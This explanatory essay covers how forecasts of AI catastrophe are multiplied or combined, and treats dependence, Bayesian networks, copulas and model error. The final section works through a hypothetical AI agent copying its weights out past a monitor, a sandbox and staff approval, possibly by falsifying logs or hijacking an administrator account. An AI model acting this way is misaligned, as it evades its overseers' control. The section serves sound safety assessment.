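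Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argued that humanity needs a workable strategy for using AGI to prevent global destruction, a solution to the technical alignment problem, and organisations able to manage the technology safely, and that failure at any of these could be fatal. Three independent, equally likely conditions would each need a probability of 46% or less to bring the chance of survival below 10%, so the conclusion depends on fairly pessimistic estimates as well as on treating survival as requiring every condition.

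Lifland gave another reason to start from survival. Lasting safety means reaching a state in which nobody deploys an AI system that could take over, but a reader of Carlsmith's premises may consider only how likely one system is to do so. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that could take over, the chance that at least one would is 64%. Lifland compared starting from survival to board games, where players often aim for a strong position instead of only avoiding defeat. Carlsmith agreed that the number of developers matters, but thought that forecasting whether we reach a good future would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI.

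As with the sub-claims of a safety case, multiplying unconditional probabilities is also too pessimistic if the conditions for survival tend to be true together. For instance, a competent civilisation might be more likely to have good strategy, research and organisations.

Lists of routes to danger have the same weakness. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), the claim that AGI could quickly outperform humans rests partly on a list of advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, any one of which is supposed to be enough. If there are ten such advantages, each with an independent 30% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one is enough is 97%. But perhaps none would be enough unless AI could get results in the physical world without years of experiments. If there is a 40% chance that it could, the overall chance can't exceed 40%, even if each advantage still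 has a 30% chance of being enough.

Critics have called this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. They add that people who describe the case for disaster as "disjunctive", meaning that any of several things could cause it, rarely do the sum and instead leave the reader to infer a high probability. Anyone who lists routes to disaster, like anyone who lists stages, should therefore say how likely each is and what they have in common.

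### One belief in two layouts

Caution about extreme figures can lower or raise the estimated risk, depending on the layout. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 50% chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next 30 years. She could divide the question in either of two ways:

- A catastrophe needs three things to happen: developers build powerful enough systems, the systems seek power, and nobody stops them.
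- Safety needs three things to happen: no catastrophe in the first decade, none in the second and none in the third.

Both lists are complete, and she can use conditional probabilities in both. If the three steps in each list are equally likely, each should get about 79%, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about 50%. But 79% feels too confident to her for such uncertain questions, so she writes 65% instead.

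| Layout | Risk with 79% for each step | Risk with 65% for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Three conditions for catastrophe | 50% | 27% |
| Three conditions for safety | 50% | 73% |

With six steps in each list, the right figure for each step would be 89%. If she wrote 75%, the risk would be 18% in one layout and 82% in the other. Soares gives a more extreme case, in which she assigns 50% to each step and the risk is 1 in 64 in one layout and 63 in 64 in the other.

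Using fewer premises reduces this effect. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with only two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Giving each premise a 50% probability makes the risk 25%, compared with 1.6% for six premises at 50% each. But each of the two premises covers far more, so it is harder to judge. The argument also covers the next few thousand years, which makes its first premise much more likely than a similar one about 2070.

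Using both layouts shows the forecaster that something is wrong with her inputs, since the risk can't be both 27% and 73%. The right answer isn't necessarily between the two. If the evidence supports 65% for each condition for catastrophe, then 27% is right, and she should raise her figures for getting safely through each decade to about 90%.

### Uncertain factors and a 1.6% estimate

An essay entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, argued that even products like Carlsmith's make the risk look too high. It starts from the fact that a low factor affects a product more than a high one does. Four factors of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%. A sixth factor can't make up for the low one, since even a factor of 100% would leave the product at 1.3%.

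The author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. A computer then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, it picked an answer to every question at random, usually from different people, and multiplied the answers. Researchers had earlier used this method to study why nobody has detected alien civilisations.

Multiplying without allowing for uncertainty gave a risk of 18.7%. But the risk was below 3% in about half the artificial forecasts and 50% or more in about 5% of them. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. That figure isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because it covers only catastrophes from AI that is out of human control, and because the contest question assumed that AGI would be invented by 2070.

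Multiplying uncertain factors can skew the results toward low values, but it doesn't reduce the average when the factors are independent. Suppose two independent factors are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Their product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 81% a quarter of the time. Three-quarters of the products are therefore 9% or lower, but the average is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%.

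The essay's low figure therefore depends on its choice of average, as the joint-failure estimates in WASH-1400 did. Suppose half the batches of a drug kill one patient in five and the other half kill one in 100,000. A patient who doesn't know which batch she has faces a 10% risk of death. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 0.16%, which would be a poor basis for deciding whether to take the drug. In the survey, the 5% of artificial forecasts with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the ordinary average, which is already more than 1.6%.

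The geometric mean is better used to combine different people's opinions. Forecasters sometimes do this because it gives more weight to someone who is confidently near 0% or 100%. But the artificial forecasts mix answers from several people, so most of them don't represent any one person's opinion.

Drawing each answer separately also treats the factors as independent. Suppose the two factors in the example are always both low or both high. The product is then 1% half the time and 81% half the time, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. Critics pointed out that reviewers of Carlsmith's report who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others.

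The essay's author found some sign of this in the survey too, but not enough to change the conclusion. The counts suggest a strong tendency for very low answers to come from a few people who were optimistic about several steps. The 42 people gave 19 answers below 10% to the six questions. If these had been spread at random, about 13 people would have given exactly one, and probably nobody would have given three or more. Instead, five people gave exactly one and three people gave three or more.

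Other critics rejected the six-step layout because it assumes that humanity is safe unless a series of things goes wrong. The author replied that a good model multiplies where several things must all happen and adds where any one of them would be enough, and that the skew would remain wherever several uncertain factors are multiplied. The reply is right about the distribution, and the essay's advice to find out whether the risk is very low or very high doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure. The most useful disagreement among the survey's respondents was over whether people could contain a misbehaving AI system, so evidence on that question would help more than most to show whether the risk is very low or very high.

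### Long lists on the pessimists' side

People who expect an AI catastrophe also sometimes multiply long lists of steps. One argument is that developers can learn from failures until AI systems become too powerful for people to correct, after which a single failure could be fatal. Suppose 24 things change at that point, and developers have a 95% chance of dealing with each. If their successes are independent, they have a 29% chance of dealing with all 24. To have a 90% chance overall, they would need about a 99.6% chance for each.

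Critics answer that this is the multiple-stage fallacy with the sides reversed. They compare it with predicting that nobody could build a good image generator because it would have to learn separately what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together. Such generators exist because one general method of learning dealt with all these problems, so they didn't have to be solved separately.

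If the 24 problems share a common solution, the chance of dealing with all of them can be much higher. Suppose there is an 80% chance that good behaviour in training carries over well to new situations. If it does, developers have a 99.5% chance of dealing with each problem, and otherwise they have a 77% chance. The overall chance of dealing with any one problem is still 95%, but the chance of dealing with all 24 is 71% instead of 29%.

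Defenders of the argument reply that early image generators produced bizarre pictures, and that developers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does little harm. The comparison therefore supports the idea that one method can solve many problems, but not that it will do so before the first failure. Some people who favour gradual development dispute that there has to be a fixed point after which failure is fatal. They argue that better controls could keep pace with more capable systems, so developers could still correct their mistakes.

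## What can be done when the dependence is unknown?

Disputes over multiplied forecasts are often about how strongly the steps depend on each other, and usually nobody has measured this. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current models of AI risk assume independent inputs. They think this is rarely justified, because AI abilities tend to rise together. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But estimating the dependence takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45, not counting groups of three or more.

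### Calculating the whole range

An analyst who knows nothing about dependence can still use the Fréchet bounds. For three parts that each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is between zero and 10%. A little knowledge narrows this range:

- If earlier failures never make a later one less likely, the chance is at least 0.1%.
- If the third part would still work at least half the time after the other two had failed, the chance is at most 5%.

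Probability bounds analysis extends this approach to uncertain inputs. It describes each input by a probability box, a pair of curves that give the lowest and highest chance that the quantity is below any given value. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews ways to account for missing information about dependence in these calculations.

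*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) applies the method to the case of an inspector who checks ten animals from an imported herd with a test that sometimes gives wrong results. The infection rate is between 0.02% and 0.32%, and an outbreak would cost between 5 and 20 million. The table shows the chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million.

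| Assumption about dependence | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs are independent | 0% | 47.7% |
| Infection rate and outbreak cost may depend on each other in any way | 0% | 50.2% |
| That pair may depend in any way on the test's accuracy | 0% | 52.5% |

Dropping the assumption of independence adds less than five percentage points to the width of the range. Most of the width comes from the poorly known inputs, so the inspector would learn more from better data on infections than from studying the dependence. Very small differences between Iskandar's results probably reflect approximation. In one case, allowing any dependence between the test's two error rates gives a slightly narrower range than assuming independence, which is impossible in an exact calculation.

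The method can take a lot of computing. With 20 uncertain inputs, each divided into five slices, there are about 95 trillion combinations, and the computer has to find the lowest and highest result for each. Iskandar suggests testing a sample of them instead.

A wide range can still be enough to decide between two designs. Suppose one design has three safeguards, and the chance that all of them fail is between zero and 2%. A second design has one safeguard, which fails 3% of the time. The first design is better under any dependence, because its chance of failure is at most 2%. If the single safeguard instead fails 1% of the time, the range no longer shows which design is better. A cautious buyer who compares worst cases would choose the single safeguard, while a buyer who expects the three safeguards to rarely fail together would choose the first design.

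### Bayesian networks and AI-enabled cyberattacks

When the range doesn't settle the decision, the analyst can try to model the shared causes. In a Bayesian network for the three pumps, an arrow runs from the weather to each pump. The network needs seven figures: the chance of freezing weather, and each pump's chance of failing in freezing and in mild weather. For ten pumps it needs 21, whereas a table of every combination of weather and failures would need 2,047. The 21 figures are enough only if the weather explains all the dependence between the pumps. If a pump's failure had ten yes-or-no causes, that pump alone could need 1,024 figures.

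*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for deciding when the cyber risk from AI becomes intolerable. The networks can combine test results, incident reports and expert judgment, but the paper acknowledges that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex one.

The research organisation SaferAI has built nine networks that model attacks by people using AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it. Each network estimates yearly damage from the number of attackers, how often they attempt an attack, their chance of success and the damage per success. In the ransomware networks, for instance, a criminal group has to get into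 a company's systems and then complete several more steps to succeed. The table shows which dependences the networks include.

| Possible dependence | How the networks treat it |
|---|---|
| Success at one step affects the next | Experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded |
| The AI's ability affects several steps | Estimates depend on the AI's score on a hacking benchmark |
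| An expert who gives high figures for one step gives high figures for others | Each simulated case uses one expert's figures throughout |
| Alternative techniques fail together | Left out: the networks treat them as independent |
| A higher chance of success attracts more attackers | Left out |
| Defenders respond to AI-assisted attacks | Left out |

Conditioning on the previous step alone is enough if no step can succeed until all the earlier ones have. Otherwise it can miss part of the dependence. For the pumps exposed to the same weather, it would give 0.1 × 0.325 × 0.325, or 1.1%, instead of the correct 1.7%, because two failures are stronger evidence of freezing weather than one.

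Using one expert's figures at a time avoids the problem in the AI risk survey, where a computer mixed different people's answers and so treated those answers as independent.

The estimates could be too low because they leave out the link between success and the number of attackers. Suppose attacks are equally likely to be hard, with 100 attempts a year and a 1% success rate, or easy, with 500 attempts a year and a 5% success rate. The expected number of successes is the average of 1 and 25, or 13 a year. Multiplying the average number of attempts (300) by the average success rate (3%) gives only 9.

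Even these simplified networks took a lot of work to fill in. One ransomware network required about 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine agreed to take part, so it used language models to estimate the effect of AI in the other eight networks. In the network that both the specialists and the models estimated, the models' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact results.

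Adding more dependences could make a network worse. According to Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper, the extra inputs may be so uncertain that they cancel out the benefit of including them. The paper recommends comparing several models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but all rank the same defence first, a company can still decide what to buy.

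### Copulas and the mortgage crisis

An analyst who suspects dependence but can't identify its cause may use a copula, a formula that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. She keeps her estimate for each part and assumes a pattern for how the parts vary together. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends copulas for modelling dependence without assuming what causes it, though SaferAI left them out of its cyber networks for simplicity.

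The Gaussian copula gives each part a hidden score from a bell curve. A part with a 10% chance of failing fails if its score is in the lowest 10% of the curve. The analyst chooses the correlation between the scores. At zero, the parts fail independently, and at one, parts with the same chance of failing always fail together.

Choosing the correlation doesn't determine how often large groups of parts fail together. In every row of the table except the first, each part fails 10% of the time and any two parts fail together about 3.2% of the time. The last row assumes a shock that disables all the parts at once 2.7% of the time, a beta factor of 0.27.

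| Pattern of dependence | Two parts fail | Three parts fail | Ten parts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Shared weather | 3.25% | 1.7% | 0.025% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 3.24% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Shock that disables every part | 3.25% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

An engineer with perfect data on pairs of parts couldn't tell the last three patterns apart, but their results differ by a factor of about 100 for ten parts.

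Banks had this problem with mortgage securities before 2008. They pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers. The safest layers lost money only if many borrowers defaulted together, so their value depended on how likely that was. *Credit models and the crisis* (2009) explains that analysts used the Gaussian copula to link the times at which borrowers default. For similar securities based on company debt, they often used the same correlation for every pair of borrowers.

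Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING*, quote a popular account of what went wrong. Analysts calculated the correlation from the prices of credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default that had existed for less than a decade. House prices had soared during that time, so few defaults happened together. When house prices fell nationwide, the correlations soared.

The analysts were like an engineer who tests the pumps only in mild weather. She would find that each pump fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, which implies a 0.0125% chance that all three fail. The true chance over the whole year is more than a hundred times as high.

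The formula had known weaknesses. In 2001, Malevergne and Sornette warned in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* that the Gaussian copula could miss as many as three in five of the extreme events that happen together. Most of the currencies and shares they tested were consistent with it, but many were also consistent with alternatives that produce more joint extremes, and ordinary data contain too few extreme events to distinguish between them. Lo and Mueller also blame managers, who ignored some of their own analysts' warnings while the securities were profitable.

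### The chance that the calculation is wrong

All of these methods can leave out an important cause or contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really a conditional probability, because it assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

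Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 1 in a million. She thinks there is a 1% chance that her model is wrong, and that the risk would be 5% if it were. The total is:

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0005

This is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so improving the design until the calculated risk was 1 in a billion would barely change the total.

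A 1% chance of error isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues estimate from hospital studies that 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong, although staff have strong reasons to get them right. They also cite audits that found errors in most of the spreadsheets examined. The theory, the model and the arithmetic can each be wrong. If each has a 99% chance of being sound, given that the earlier ones are sound, the chance of at least one flaw is about 3%.

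The weak point of the method is the estimate of the risk if the model is wrong, here 5%, which is usually a guess. A reasonable starting point is the risk the analyst would have estimated without the calculation. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that an error might just as well mean that the risk is lower, by noting that a calculated risk close to zero can hardly be any lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case, in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in the reasoning.

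A second, independent argument can reduce the error term. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed 1 time in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about 6 in a million. If a tenth of the flaws are shared, for instance because both arguments use the same data, the total risk falls only to about 55 in a million.

The error term matters less for estimates that are already high. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are not tiny. If a model's forecast is 5% and the risk is 20% when the model is wrong, a 1% chance that it is wrong would raise the total only to 5.15%. But forecasters may have much more doubt about models of AI risk, and a 30% chance that the model is wrong would raise the total to 9.5%.

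### Three safeguards around an AI system

The following assessment uses invented numbers. A company runs an AI agent on its own network and wants to know how likely the agent would be to succeed if it tried to copy its weights to an outside computer. There are three safeguards:

- A second AI model monitors the agent and would miss 10% of attempts.
- A sandbox confines the agent, with a 2% chance of a hole that it could use.
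- Staff have to approve large transfers of data, and would wrongly approve 20% of attempts.

An analyst can see which chances to multiply by stating the claim both ways. The weights get out if the monitor misses the attempt, the sandbox fails and the staff approve the transfer. They stay in if any one of these safeguards works. If the safeguards are independent, the analyst therefore multiplies their chances of failure. Multiplying their chances of success would give 70.6%, the chance that all three work, although one would be enough.

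The analyst names two causes that could weaken more than one safeguard at once. The agent may be more capable than its tests suggested, which would weaken every safeguard. It might also falsify an activity log that both the monitor and the staff rely on. The analyst puts numbers only on the first cause, giving it a 10% chance.

| What fails | Agent as capable as tested | Agent more capable | Overall |
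|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Sandbox | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Staff approval | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| All three | 0.0075% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

This is a small Bayesian network with seven inputs. It gives a risk of 0.4%, ten times the 0.04% (0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2) calculated under independence. The true risk could be higher still, because the network leaves out the falsified log.

The analyst also adds a term for model error. She thinks there is a 5% chance that she has missed a way around all three safeguards, such as an administrator's account that the agent could take over. If so, she gives the agent a 20% chance of escaping. The total risk is therefore one percentage point (5% × 20%) plus 95% of the calculated risk.

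| Assumption about the safeguards | Calculated risk | Risk with model error |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0% | 1.00% |
| Independent | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| Shared cause: hidden capability | 0.40% | 1.38% |
| Highest possible | 2% | 2.90% |

**Finding the input that matters.** However the safeguards depend on each other, the design passes if the company accepts a risk of up to 3% and fails if the risk must be below 1%. It fails the stricter limit because the model-error term alone reaches 1%. *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) discusses how to find the most influential inputs when the numbers are this uncertain. Here the analyst can start from 1.38% and change one input at a time.

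| Change | New risk |
|---|---|
| Halve the monitor's failure rate | 1.19% |
| Establish that the agent has no hidden capability | 1.01% |
| Halve the chance of a missed way around the safeguards | 0.89% |
| Halve the agent's chance of escaping by such a route | 0.88% |

Only the last two changes bring the risk below 1%. Before it buys a better monitor, the company should therefore pay outsiders to look for routes that the analysis missed.

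With a limit of 2%, the design passes with a risk of 1.38%, but dependence now matters because the risk would exceed the limit if the chance of hidden capability rose above about 27%. The company would therefore have to reassess that chance whenever it installed a more capable agent, even if the safeguards stayed the same.
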